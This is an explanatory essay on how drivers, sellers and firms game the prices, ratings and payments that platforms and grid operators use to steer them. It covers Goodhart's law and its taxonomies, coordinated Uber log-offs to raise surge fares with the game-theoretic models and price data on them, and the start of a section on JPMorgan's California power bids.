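# How participants game the prices and ratings that platforms use to control them

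## What it means to game a signal used for control

Operators of large markets use numbers to steer people and firms. A ride-hailing company posts a surge price to draw drivers to busy streets, and an electricity market pays power plants by formula so that supply keeps up with demand. Online shops rank sellers so that buyers find good products, and public leaderboards rank AI models so that users can choose among them. Participants game such a number when they move it in their own favour without delivering what the operator wanted it to produce. Economists and policy researchers have long known the general problem as Goodhart's law. It is more acute on platforms because the people being steered also supply most of the data behind the number.

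All these markets use the same feedback loop. Agents drive, generate power, sell goods or release models. The operator measures part of what they do, computes a signal from the measurements and attaches a reward to it, usually money or customers. The agents adjust to the reward, and the operator measures again. When the loop works, it can run a market that nobody could manage by command. For example, a high surge price brings out drivers who would have stayed at home, which shortens waits and brings the price back down. But the app also raises the price when drivers log off together to make it register a shortage.

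An *operator* is a platform, market operator or regulator that uses a *control signal* to steer *agents* towards a *goal*, such as short waits or reliable power. The agents are people, firms or programs that pursue their own aims. The control signal is a price, payment, rating or rank that the operator computes from observed behaviour. An agent can raise the signal by advancing the goal, which is *improvement*, or change it in its own favour without advancing the goal, which is *gaming*.

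The formula M = G + X helps distinguish improvement from gaming. M is the signal, G is the agent's real contribution to the goal, and X is everything else that enters the measurement. Improvement adds to G, and gaming adds to X. The operator sees only the sum, so a two-point rise looks the same from either source. Motive doesn't separate the two, since a driver who goes to a busy district only for the money still shortens someone's wait. Legality doesn't either, since some gaming is fraud and some breaks no rule.

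### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that his estimates showed a fairly stable relationship between the stock of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result to argue that it could manage the money supply through interest rates and drop the direct limits on lending that had bound the main banks almost continuously since 1939. The change came in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

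Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the new regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They competed so hard that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. This would raise the measured stock of money without financing anything. He also noticed that equations of this type performed poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide.

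Charles Goodhart coined Goodhart's law as a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975, naming it after himself. It held that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In his later entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the sentence as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also adds something that people who quote the law tend to leave out, which is that authorities who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may hold back when they see others manipulating the result.

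The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, arguably before Goodhart. It holds that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors.

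By the definitions above, the British banks of 1972 were hardly gaming. Nobody paid them to raise the money supply figure. They wanted deposits and profits, and the figure moved as a by-product. Gaming is therefore only one kind of case that Goodhart's law covers.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures by mechanism in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds, which Garrabrant had set out earlier with examples from basketball in a post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

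*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting for a high M selects for a high G and also for a lucky X. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player in the game, who was only 6′3″ according to Garrabrant. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, products that score four points above average are, on average, only two points above average in quality. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four because the top scorer is still the best choice. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that it should be named after Goodhart, since the measure is no worse a guide after selection than before.

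*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values of a measure so extreme that its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary people, greater height goes with better basketball. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so a scout who signed him for his height would have chosen badly.

*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervening on a proxy that does not cause the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant give a subtler case, in which a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. This can happen even if the regulator understood the wind correctly beforehand, because its own action altered the relationship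 it relied on.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's and whose actions break the relationship between the measure and what the regulator wants. In the basketball example, aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Regressional and extremal failures can occur when an operator only selects from existing options, while causal failure requires the operator to intervene. Gaming belongs in the adversarial class, but the agents who do it work through the other three mechanisms. A seller can add to X directly, as the lying player does, or can push a score into a range where it was never very informative. The adversarial class therefore differs from the others mainly in who causes the failure and why. Garrabrant calls it the primary mechanism behind the original law, which fits the banks of 1972 only if "adversary" means anyone with their own aims.

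### Agents who know the metric

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial class by the source of the agent's motive. In the first group, adversarial misalignment, the operator has offered the agent nothing. The agent knows which metric the operator will use and acts so that the operator's choice serves the agent.

In their model for this, which they name after Campbell, the regulator selects on M<sub>R</sub> = G<sub>R</sub> + X, its own goal plus some noise. The agent, having seen this, selects on M<sub>A</sub> = G<sub>A</sub> · X, its own goal multiplied by the same noise. Across all possible cases, with noise that averages zero, M<sub>A</sub> is useless as a guide to the agent's goal, because X is negative as often as it is positive. But the regulator keeps only the cases with a high M<sub>R</sub>, which tend to have a high X. This selection makes a high M<sub>A</sub> go with a high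 G<sub>A</sub> among the remaining cases.

Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores above a threshold on a test, and the score reflects both ability and a knack for tests. A placement agency that earns a fee for each client hired can sign up people who have the knack. Without coaching them or faking any answers, the agency can fill the list of hires with its clients, some of them in place of more able candidates.

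Many electricity grids set prices with an optimization program whose criteria are publicly known. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an owner of plants or power lines can time maintenance to move those prices, and cites Enron as having done so legally. This works because the owner can predict how the program will respond to an outage. One defence, which Garrabrant mentions, is therefore to keep the metric secret. He does not expect this to hold against a very capable adversary, and he regards the general problem as very hard.

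### Rewards that create the motive

The second group is what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, in which the operator tries to align the agent by rewarding it for raising the metric, M<sub>R</sub>. The agent's new goal is then its old goal plus M<sub>R</sub>. It looks for the easiest way to raise M<sub>R</sub>, and may find a cause of the metric that the operator had ignored.

The name refers to a story about colonial India. The British authorities, worried by the number of cobras in Delhi, paid a bounty for dead ones. People began to breed cobras for the bounty. When the authorities found out and cancelled it, the breeders released their snakes, which left more cobras than before. Nobody had a reason to breed cobras until the bounty made it profitable, so the authorities could not have predicted the breeding from records of past kills.

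The story is historically doubtful. Manheim and Garrabrant call it "supposed", and a magazine column, The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), found little evidence for it. The fullest check is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, for which the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, went through newspapers and government files. Bounties did exist. The Madras Presidency paid out £15,728 in a single year, then halved the rate and restricted it to cobras in May 1873. That autumn, a London newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding snakes for the money, but gave a reason to doubt it, which was that the extensive scrub had plenty of wild snakes to catch. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that breeding in confinement was "highly improbable". The snake-rescue group found no record of a breeding operation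 or a prosecution. The German economist Horst Siebert turned the anecdote into a term in 2001.

A missing record does not prove that nobody ever bred a cobra, and a snake-rescue society has reasons to dislike the story. Still, the burden of proof is on those who tell it as fact. The files contain a more instructive example than the legend. In 1877 the Bombay government declined to raise its bounty because it expected a higher one to encourage breeding. It cited no case of breeding, so here an operator argued against a larger reward only because it foresaw a way to game its signal.

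Hanoi's 1902 rat bounty is the safer example of a bounty that people gamed. The French colonial government paid one cent for each rat's tail, and officials soon noticed live rats without tails. The catchers had cut off the tails and released the animals to breed. The government wanted fewer rats, but the signal it paid for was the number of tails, which catchers could increase without killing any rats.

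Platforms work mostly in this second way. A seller cares about its rank because the operator sends more customers to higher-ranked sellers, and a driver cares about the surge multiplier because it raises the fare. Manheim and Garrabrant add that an agent can respond to such a reward through selection alone, without altering any cause. A school paid for its average test score can raise the average by turning away weak applicants, even though no pupil has learned more.

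### Is "adversarial" too broad?

Lying about one's height, scheduling a power plant's maintenance and breeding snakes have little in common except that each involves someone with other aims. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objected on these grounds that the adversarial class was too broad to be of much use. It also objected that the other three classes have statistical definitions while this one refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the four do not overlap. The critic later softened on both points, accepting that the class was good to have but still wanting it subdivided.

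Replying in the comments, Manheim agreed that the adversarial kind was less clear than the rest and pointed to the more detailed list in his 2019 paper. It lists five ways several agents can produce a failure that one alone would not.

- *Accidental steering*: agents jointly push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not foresee. Fishing fleets in separate regions each take a catch that looks safe locally, and together they collapse the stock.
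- *Coordination failure*: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when scientists whose projects would all do good spend their effort competing for the same grants.
- *Adversarial optimization*: an opponent studies how a victim decides and steers it into the cases it handles badly. Some traders make real trades in order to set off other traders' buying or selling.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence. Manheim's examples include false reviews, and also discouraging reviews from the customers likely to be least satisfied.
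- *Goal co-option*: an opponent gains control of the system that the victim runs on, and changes its objective, its data or its output.

Manheim treats incentive payments as something that can create or magnify any of the five entries, not as a sixth. This seems right for platforms, where a reward is always present and the methods vary.

The list partly answers the objection. It separates genuine acts that an agent chooses for their effect on the signal from false evidence. This distinction matters in practice because an audit can expose a forged review far more easily than a well-timed outage. But the list also widens the subject, since its first two entries involve no adversary. In a draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim wrote that he meant the list to be exhaustive and free of overlap but could not say that it was either. In the published version, he calls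 it conceptually complete but notes that the examples mostly involve two parties and that larger groups may fail in distinct ways.

### Two sellers and one slot

An example with invented numbers shows what gaming costs. Two sellers compete for the top slot on a shopping site, which goes to the seller with the higher score. Seller A has quality 7 and seller B has quality 6. The slot is worth 50 to either seller. Either can buy two extra points of score for 10, without improving the product.

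| Who games | A's score | B's score | Who gets the slot | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 6 | A | 50 | 0 |
| Only B | 7 | 8 | B | 0 | 40 |
| Both | 9 | 8 | A | 40 | −10 |
| Only A | 9 | 6 | A | 40 | 0 |

If neither seller games, the score does its job. If only B can game, because A has scruples or does not know where to buy points, then B takes the slot and buyers get the worse product. This harm is *misallocation*. If both game, A is back on top and a buyer who looks only at the ranking would notice nothing wrong, but the sellers have spent 20 to restore the order they started with. This harm is *waste*. (Where the money goes to a broker, part of it is a transfer, and society loses only the work and materials that went into producing the false points.)

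If the 10 spent had bought two points of real quality, every number in the table would be the same. But B would deserve the slot when only B invested, and buyers would get better goods. We therefore can't tell gaming from real improvement by looking at the sellers' incentives or the score.

The contest also never settles. When both game, B spends 10 and gains nothing, so it prefers to stop. Once B stops, A no longer needs its extra points and stops too. Then B can win by gaming again, and A has to respond. No row of the table is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice.

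An equilibrium exists if the sellers choose at random whether to game, with A gaming 80% of the time and B 20%. On average, A earns 40 and B earns nothing whether they game or not, so neither has a reason to change its odds. B gets the slot only when it games and A does not, which happens 4% of the time. The sellers spend 10 on average, and 8 of that comes from A. In this example, the better seller does most of the gaming to keep a slot it would have held for free if nobody could buy points.

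Raising the price of points does not help at first. At a price of 25, each seller games the ranking half the time in equilibrium, average spending rises to 25, and the worse seller holds the slot a quarter of the time, because A can no longer afford to defend itself as often. Gaming stops only when it costs more than the slot is worth. Real sellers do not randomize this neatly, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but an operator cannot assume that making gaming somewhat more expensive improves the ranking.

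## Ride-hailing drivers who log off to raise the surge price

Ride-hailing drivers have to cooperate to raise the surge price, because one driver has little effect on it. They log off together, wait until the app registers a shortage, and log back on when the fare has risen.

### How the app infers a shortage

Surge pricing temporarily raises fares at times and places where riders outnumber free drivers. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) divides an Uber fare into a base cost and a surge fee. The base cost, much like a taxi fare, consists of fixed fees plus a charge per minute and per mile. The surge fee depends on the balance of supply and demand. Uber intends it to lead some riders to wait or take the bus and to draw some drivers to the busy area.

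Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) explain in *Driver Surge Pricing* that drivers who are logged in and free see a map of where surge applies. They also mention that surge helps to prevent what economists call a wild goose chase. When free drivers are scarce, the nearest one is usually far away, so drivers spend much of their time on long pickups.

Uber does not publish its surge-pricing algorithm, but in outline it compares ride requests with the number of available drivers nearby. A driver counts as available only while the app is on. Drivers parked outside an airport terminal can therefore lower the count in seconds by logging off, which can raise the price even though they are still close enough to pick up riders.

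### Forum posts and an airport parking lot

In August 2017 the University of Warwick announced a study of Uber drivers by Mareike Möhlmann and Ola Henfridsson of its business school and Lior Zalmanson of New York University. They interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts on the drivers' forum UberPeople.net. In one exchange a driver wrote "Guys stay logged off until surge". Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that the company already knew because it happened every week. Yu, Ma and Wierman quote a similar post from 2016 in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022), in which a driver at Los Angeles airport wanted colleagues to take turns holding up a sign that told everyone to stay logged off until fares reached 2.5 times the normal rate.

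Forum posts show that drivers had the idea of logging off to raise the surge price and thought it worked, but they don't show that any price changed. Zalmanson himself was cautious, saying that the team had found "some incidents" in which drivers attempted to coordinate (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*).

Better evidence comes from a local television report in May 2019. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described drivers at the airport, outside Washington, switching off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. They did this in a parking lot that held 120 to 150 drivers, who sometimes waited for hours. One driver explained on camera that they knew when the planes landed and switched off five minutes before. The surge would climb to $10, $12 or sometimes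 $19, and then they all switched back on to collect it.

Uber told ABC News that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. Lyft treated it as alleged fraud, for which it could remove drivers from the platform. In June, WJLA reported that drivers in other parts of the country had described the same practice, though it found no sign of it at Washington's two other main airports. Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app* covers this second report and a further statement in which Uber conceded that natural and manipulated surges can be difficult to tell apart. That concession weakens Uber's claim that the behaviour was not widespread, because a company that cannot reliably recognize manipulated surges cannot be sure how common they are.

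The drivers did not deny what they were doing, and told WJLA that Uber paid too little, kept 35 to 40 per cent of the fare and answered to nobody. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, said its members were finding ways to cover basic needs within the companies' terms. Lyft said most of its drivers averaged $20 an hour, while a spokeswoman for the Independent Drivers Guild told Salon that some drivers in Washington made as little as $5. Both could be true, since Lyft was describing most of its drivers and the Guild was describing the lowest earners.

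The Warwick and New York researchers put more weight on opaque management. Uber gave drivers different commission rates and bonus targets without explaining how it calculated them, and drivers with a problem could only send an email. Some drivers believed the app stopped offering them rides when they came close to a bonus. Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, quotes the researchers' list of responses to this treatment: "guessing, resisting, switching and gaming". Drivers also gamed UberPOOL, in which strangers share a car, by accepting the first passenger and then logging off to avoid a detour for the second.

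Even if the drivers' grievance is fair, logging off makes riders wait longer and pay more, and it brings no extra drivers to the airport until the price has already risen. But the grievance may help explain why more than a hundred drivers choose to cooperate when they could undercut each other.

### A game for two drivers

Schröder and colleagues use a game with two drivers to work out when logging off pays. Each driver can serve one rider, and the average number of riders, D, lies between one and two. S is the number of drivers online. If S is at least as large as D, riders pay only the base fare. Otherwise they pay

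fare = base fare + maximum surge × (D − S) / D.

Suppose the base fare is $20 and the maximum surge is $15. The fare is then $20 with both drivers online and $35 with both offline. With only one online, the fare depends on D.

A driver who has logged off can still earn money by logging back on and accepting a rider before the fare adjusts. If both drivers logged off, they share the riders equally at $35. If only one logged off, the driver who stayed online gets the first rider, and the other gets a ride only if there is a second rider.

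Take D = 1.2, which means that one rider is certain and a second turns up a fifth of the time.

- Both stay online: each has a 60% chance of a $20 ride, worth 0.6 × 20 = $12.
- Both log off: each has a 60% chance of a $35 ride, worth 0.6 × 35 = $21.
- Only one logs off: the fare is 20 + 15 × 0.2/1.2 = $22.50. The online driver earns all of it, and the offline driver earns 0.2 × 22.50 = $4.50 on average.

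Each driver would earn $21 if both logged off and $12 if both stayed online. But each does better by staying online whatever the other does. If the other logs off, the driver who stays earns $22.50, and if the other stays, logging off only loses money. So both stay online and earn $12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

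The same arithmetic gives different games at higher demand.

| Average riders (D) | Both online | Both offline | Online, other offline | Offline, other online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12 | $21 | $22.50 | $4.50 |
| 1.5 | $15 | $26.25 | $25 | $12.50 |
| 1.8 | $18 | $31.50 | $26.67 | $21.33 |

At 1.5 riders, the fare with one driver online is 20 + 15 × 0.5/1.5 = $25. A driver now earns more by logging off if the other driver logs off ($26.25 rather than $25), but still earns more by staying online if the other stays online ($15 rather than $12.50). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, both drivers logging off or both staying online, and which one occurs depends on whether they trust each other. With these fares, a driver earns more on average by logging off only if he or she is more than two-thirds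 sure that the other will too. Drivers who share a parking lot can become that sure by talking to each other.

At 1.8 riders, the fare with one driver online is 20 + 15 × 0.8/1.8 = $26.67, and the offline driver earns 0.8 × 26.67 = $21.33. A driver now earns more by logging off, whatever the other driver does, so logging off requires no trust. With these fares, as the number of riders rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at about 1.38 riders and stops being a stag hunt at about 1.63.

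All these figures assume that riders accept any fare. Schröder and colleagues also let demand fall as the fare rises. In the strongest response they plot, each extra dollar on a $20 base fare would put off 1.5% of riders. At D = 1.8, two offline drivers would then earn $24.41 each instead of $31.50. If only one went offline, that driver would earn $16.53 and the one still online would earn $26.67. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma, and both drivers stay online. Drivers therefore gain less from logging off when riders can easily take a train, and are most tempted to do it where riders are numerous and have no alternative.

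### From two drivers to a full parking lot

When there are many drivers, a driver no longer has a reason to log off alone. Suppose 150 drivers face 150 riders and the maximum surge is again $15. One driver who logs off raises the fare by 15/150, or 10 cents. If riders respond to price at all, this driver risks going without a ride, while the 149 others collect the 10 cents. Each driver is better off online, whatever the others do, even though all of them might gain by logging off together.

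Schröder and colleagues estimate that gain by simulating an airport with 160 drivers. Two potential riders a minute check the fare, and a round trip takes half an hour. With every driver online, about 100 are idle at any moment, the fare stays at $16 and drivers average $12 an hour. As a group they earn most when 91 of them are offline. The fare then rises to $27.14 and average earnings rise to $14.39 an hour, a fifth more. About 29% of riders give up because the fare is too high.

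Only the 69 drivers who are online gain, so the group has to take turns logging off. In the simulation, each driver stays off for at most 20 minutes and joins only one log-off per ride. This produces short, regular price spikes of nearly equal height. The simulation shows that the incentives are enough to cause such spikes, but not that they do so anywhere. Schröder and colleagues also chose some of the settings so that surges would appear.

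### Traces in 28 million price estimates

Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019 to look for real spikes. The estimates cover 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents and were taken every 2 to 30 seconds. Sixty-three of the routes start at airports and the rest at convention centres, train stations and other city locations.

They began with Reagan airport, where drivers had already admitted the practice. Long surges in the morning and late afternoon coincided with heavy traffic, which keeps drivers busy for longer and so genuinely reduces supply. But between about 7 p.m. and 3 a.m. on the day they examined most closely, the surge fee repeatedly jumped to around $10 for about 20 minutes and then dropped.

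Passengers coming off planes did not explain these jumps well. Schröder and colleagues estimated demand from the number of seats on arriving aircraft, and the correlation between this estimate and the surge fee that evening was at most 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. Taxi records from 2017 also showed fairly constant demand through the day. They also found almost no surge on Uber Black, the company's premium service, although a sudden crowd of passengers would probably have pushed up its price too.

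To search for the pattern elsewhere, the researchers had to separate surges from ordinary changes in fare. They divided each fare by its base cost at that minute and calculated how much the ratio changed from one minute to the next. They then left out the minutes with no change and fitted two bell curves, both centred on zero, to the remaining changes. The narrow curve captures rounding and slow drift in the base cost as traffic changes, while the broad curve captures fast jumps in the surge fee. For a sample of locations, the typical slow change was about 0.3% of the base cost and the typical fast change about 5%.

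Two numbers describe a route, the size of its fast price changes and their share of all price changes. Both were high at Reagan and on routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and New York. San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent surges, and Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surges.

The method can show that a price jumped but not why. Schröder and colleagues had no data on how many drivers were online, which they accept may be needed to confirm an artificial shortage. All 12 train stations in the sample showed fairly strong surges, which might reflect many passengers ordering cars at once when a train arrives. The routes did not fall into separate groups, so deciding which ones are suspicious is partly a matter of judgement.

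Even a regular cycle can arise without collusion. Yu and colleagues cite work by Daniel Freund and Garrett van Ryzin in which a pricing rule with only two levels, high and low, makes driver supply swing back and forth even when drivers don't act strategically. The evidence for Reagan is good because the price record matches what the drivers said, but for Warsaw or Chennai, the price record alone supports only a reasonable suspicion of log-offs.

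### When log-offs lower drivers' pay

Yu and colleagues ask whether log-offs make drivers better off in the long run. In their model, drivers and riders arrive in one district at steady rates, and the platform can change the price only gradually. If all drivers stay online, the platform can settle at a price where riders take drivers as fast as new ones arrive. But drivers can also follow a rule of thumb in which they all log off when the price falls to a lower limit and all return when it reaches an upper one. The price then rises and falls indefinitely.

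This cycle can be a Nash equilibrium. A driver who logs on before the others would be alone in the district and have to travel far to reach each rider. A driver who logs off before the others gives up a chance of a ride now and waits longer for the next peak. If the loss from waiting is large enough, neither driver does better than by following the cycle.

In the worked example, one driver and five potential riders arrive per unit of time. The riders' maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at a price of 0.8, one rider accepts for each driver who arrives. Drivers log off when the price falls to 0.3 and return when it reaches 0.9. The price rises by 0.1 per unit of time while they are offline and falls at the same rate while they are online, so each phase lasts six units.

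All twelve drivers who arrive during a full cycle have to find riders in the online half, so they need riders at twice the normal rate, and only a lower price will attract that many. The first drivers back collect 0.9, but the price keeps falling, and the average ride pays 0.525 instead of 0.8. Drivers also spend more time waiting. After subtracting the cost of their time, drivers as a group earn 0.161 per unit of time, 78% less than the 0.7325 they earn at the steady price.

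Riders gain overall in this example because many of them travel cheaply. This assumes that riders who find no driver leave at once and lose nothing by it. The total welfare of riders and drivers still falls by more than half.

Yu and colleagues prove that drivers lose from any stable cycle of this kind when the market is dense enough, meaning that there are many free drivers and pickups are short. The proof also assumes a mild condition on what riders are willing to pay, which common distributions meet. If prices rise and fall at the same speed, drivers are certain to lose unless a discount equal to the combined cost of the pickup to rider and driver would double demand. Such a large response is unlikely when a pickup takes only a few minutes.

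Joint log-offs raise average pay by a fifth in one model and cut it by more than three-quarters in the other, and much of the difference comes from the models' starting conditions. The simulated airport has a fixed group of 160 drivers, about 100 of them idle, and a fare stuck at the base rate, so drivers can raise the fare by withholding supply, as a cartel does. Yu and colleagues start from a price that already clears the market, and every driver who arrives must eventually get a passenger, so each log-off creates a backlog of drivers that only low fares can clear.

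An airport lot where drivers wait for hours looks more like the first model. But if log-offs raise pay there, more drivers will probably join the queue, which would make the airport more like the second. Neither model uses earnings records from Reagan, so the drivers may have profited on a given evening, as they believe, without earning more over a year.

### DoorDash and the seven-dollar order

Food couriers have gamed a pay formula without logging off. DoorDash, a delivery platform, raises the pay for an order each time a driver declines it. This is sensible because drivers often know better than the platform that an address is hard to reach or a restaurant is slow, and DoorDash can learn about such problems from their refusals. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 news report that many drivers were collectively declining every order until it paid at least $7. Refusals made under such an agreement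 don't help DoorDash identify difficult orders.

DoorDash's pay is easier for workers to influence than a surge price, because it depends on a few people's decisions about a single order, while surge depends on all the drivers in an area. Yu and colleagues see a general trade-off in which finer-grained control could suit each job better but is also easier to manipulate.

### What an operator can do

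Yu and colleagues propose a price floor as a remedy. In their example, the online half of the cycle has to attract riders at twice the normal rate, which happens only if the price falls far enough. A floor that stops the fall leaves some drivers without riders at the end of each cycle, so the cycle cannot repeat. When prices rise and fall at equal speed, a rule of thumb is to set the floor at the price where demand would be double its ideal level. With the numbers above, any floor between 0.6 and 0.8 works, while a higher one would rule out the ideal price.

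A platform would need to know its demand curve fairly well to apply this rule. The proof also covers only the simple practice of logging off at one price and returning at another, so drivers might find a more complicated strategy. Uber's base fare is already a kind of floor, but drivers at Reagan logged off anyway, so a useful floor would have to be higher. A higher floor would also answer part of the drivers' complaint about pay.

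A platform could instead raise prices so slowly that drivers would lose more by waiting offline than they would gain from the surge. Yu and colleagues consider this impractical. A driver who makes $20 an hour earns about 33 cents a minute, so the surge would have to rise more slowly than that. A $10 surge would then take at least half an hour to build, and a real rush might be over by then.

Uber responded at Reagan by capping the surge fee. Schröder and colleagues doubt that caps help, and their June 2019 data still show repeated evening surges there, all about equally high because of the cap. A cap can even make matters worse when riders are sensitive to price. Suppose there are two riders for the two drivers, and each extra dollar again puts off 1.5% of riders. With a maximum surge of $15, a driver whose colleague has logged off earns $27.50 by staying online and about $27.13 by logging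 off too, so one driver stays online. With a cap of $10, those figures become $25 and $25.50, so both log off, and riders pay $30 instead of $27.50. The lower maximum drives away fewer riders, which makes it safer for both drivers to log off. The differences in earnings are small and depend on the numbers chosen, but the example shows that an operator cannot assume a cap will help.

Schröder and colleagues prefer to change the conditions that make logging off profitable. Shared rides reduce the number of cars that riders need, and better public transport gives them an alternative. Both measures seem sound, but public transport is mostly up to cities, not platforms.

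Tripathy's 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, compares two more direct remedies. The platform can pay a bonus that removes the gain from collusion, or impose a freeze period during which drivers who have logged off cannot log back on. Tripathy finds that a freeze of the right length stops collusion at no direct cost to the platform, whereas the bonus comes out of the platform's revenue. The journal version, *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (2023), reaches the same conclusion.

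A freeze on logging back in directly counters the tactic, because a log-off pays only if the driver can return while the fare is still high. But it would also catch drivers who switched off for a short break. The Warwick and New York researchers found that most of the drivers they studied also worked for rival apps, so a frozen driver might take the next ride from a competitor. A platform that counted only its direct costs would miss these effects.

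Tripathy also finds that a platform does not always want to stop log-offs, because it earns more too if enough riders still order at the higher price. A platform that takes a share of every fare therefore has mixed motives in deciding how hard to look for manipulated surges. Collusion is most likely where riders are moderately sensitive to waiting.

Uber's largest published change to surge addressed a problem other than drivers logging off. Surge used to multiply a driver's pay, so a surge of 1.6 added $6 to a $10 trip and $24 to a $40 trip. Under the newer additive surge, a driver gets roughly the same extra amount on either trip, for example $7.80, with an adjustment for very long trips. Garg and Nazerzadeh, one of whom worked at Uber, provide the theory behind this change.

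In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, the market switches at random between surge and normal periods, and each trip pays the rate in force when it begins. Under multiplicative surge, a long trip keeps the high rate even if the surge ends on the way, so drivers can gain by rejecting short trips during a surge. In normal periods they can gain by rejecting long trips, which might make them miss the next surge. A pay rule is *incentive compatible* here if drivers earn most by accepting every trip. They derive such a rule and find that additive surge comes close to it, and that additive surge does better than multiplicative surge on data from RideAustin, another ride-hailing service.

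Additive surge reduces cherry-picking, but drivers can still manipulate the count of online drivers just as easily. The drivers at Reagan National Airport quoted their surges in dollars, not multiples, which suggests that they were already gaming the additive version.

### Pay and prices since 2024

Lyft has since changed two things that drivers complained about. In February 2024 it began to guarantee drivers at least 70% of what riders pay each week, after external fees such as taxes (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026, *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*). It also began to show drivers how each fare was divided, instead of only weekly totals. The policy started in selected large markets and went nationwide three months later.

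Li and colleagues used this staggered start to measure the effects, with data from Lyft on about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets. Depending on the statistical model, drivers spent 8.6% to 33.3% more hours a week driving for Lyft, and earned more per hour. The study also found some evidence that greater transparency may have led drivers to behave strategically.

The guarantee may weaken the grievance that leads drivers to log off, but they still have an incentive to do it, because a driver on the guaranteed minimum receives 70 cents of every extra dollar riders pay, including dollars from a manipulated surge.

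Riders' fares may now depend on more than scarcity. *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*, from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, cites a Consumer Reports investigation which found that both companies routinely charged customers significantly different prices for rides ordered at roughly the same time. On one route in Minneapolis, the difference was 50%. A repeat of the 2019 price study today would have to separate such differences between customers from real surges.

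It is unclear whether log-offs still work. *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) refers to increasing evidence that service providers collude to create artificial shortages. But *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026), a study of drivers who use AI agents, supports its account of log-offs only with the 2019 price data and theoretical models. It also notes that platforms have still not fully explained their algorithms to workers. Uber said in 2019 that it had taken steps against the practice, and those steps may have ended it. The lack of recent reports is weak evidence that they did, because drivers have good reason to keep quiet. After WJLA's first report, drivers in other parts of the country were upset that the secret was out, and members of a Reddit thread joked that the first rule of "Surge Club" was not to talk about it.

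## Power-plant bids written to collect make-whole payments

A company that controls a few power plants can raise its payments from a grid operator on its own. The bank JPMorgan did this in California between 2010 and 2012. Its traders wrote bids that caused the grid operator's software to schedule expensive plants as if they were cheap, then collected make-whole payments, which are meant to keep plants from losing money. The fullest account is *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled the case. It was issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States.

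### How a grid operator chooses plants

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the state's wholesale electricity market. Plant owners tell it how much power they can supply and at what price, and its software accepts the cheapest bids until supply meets demand. The most expensive accepted bid sets the market price, and every accepted plant receives that price, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn's account of the case.

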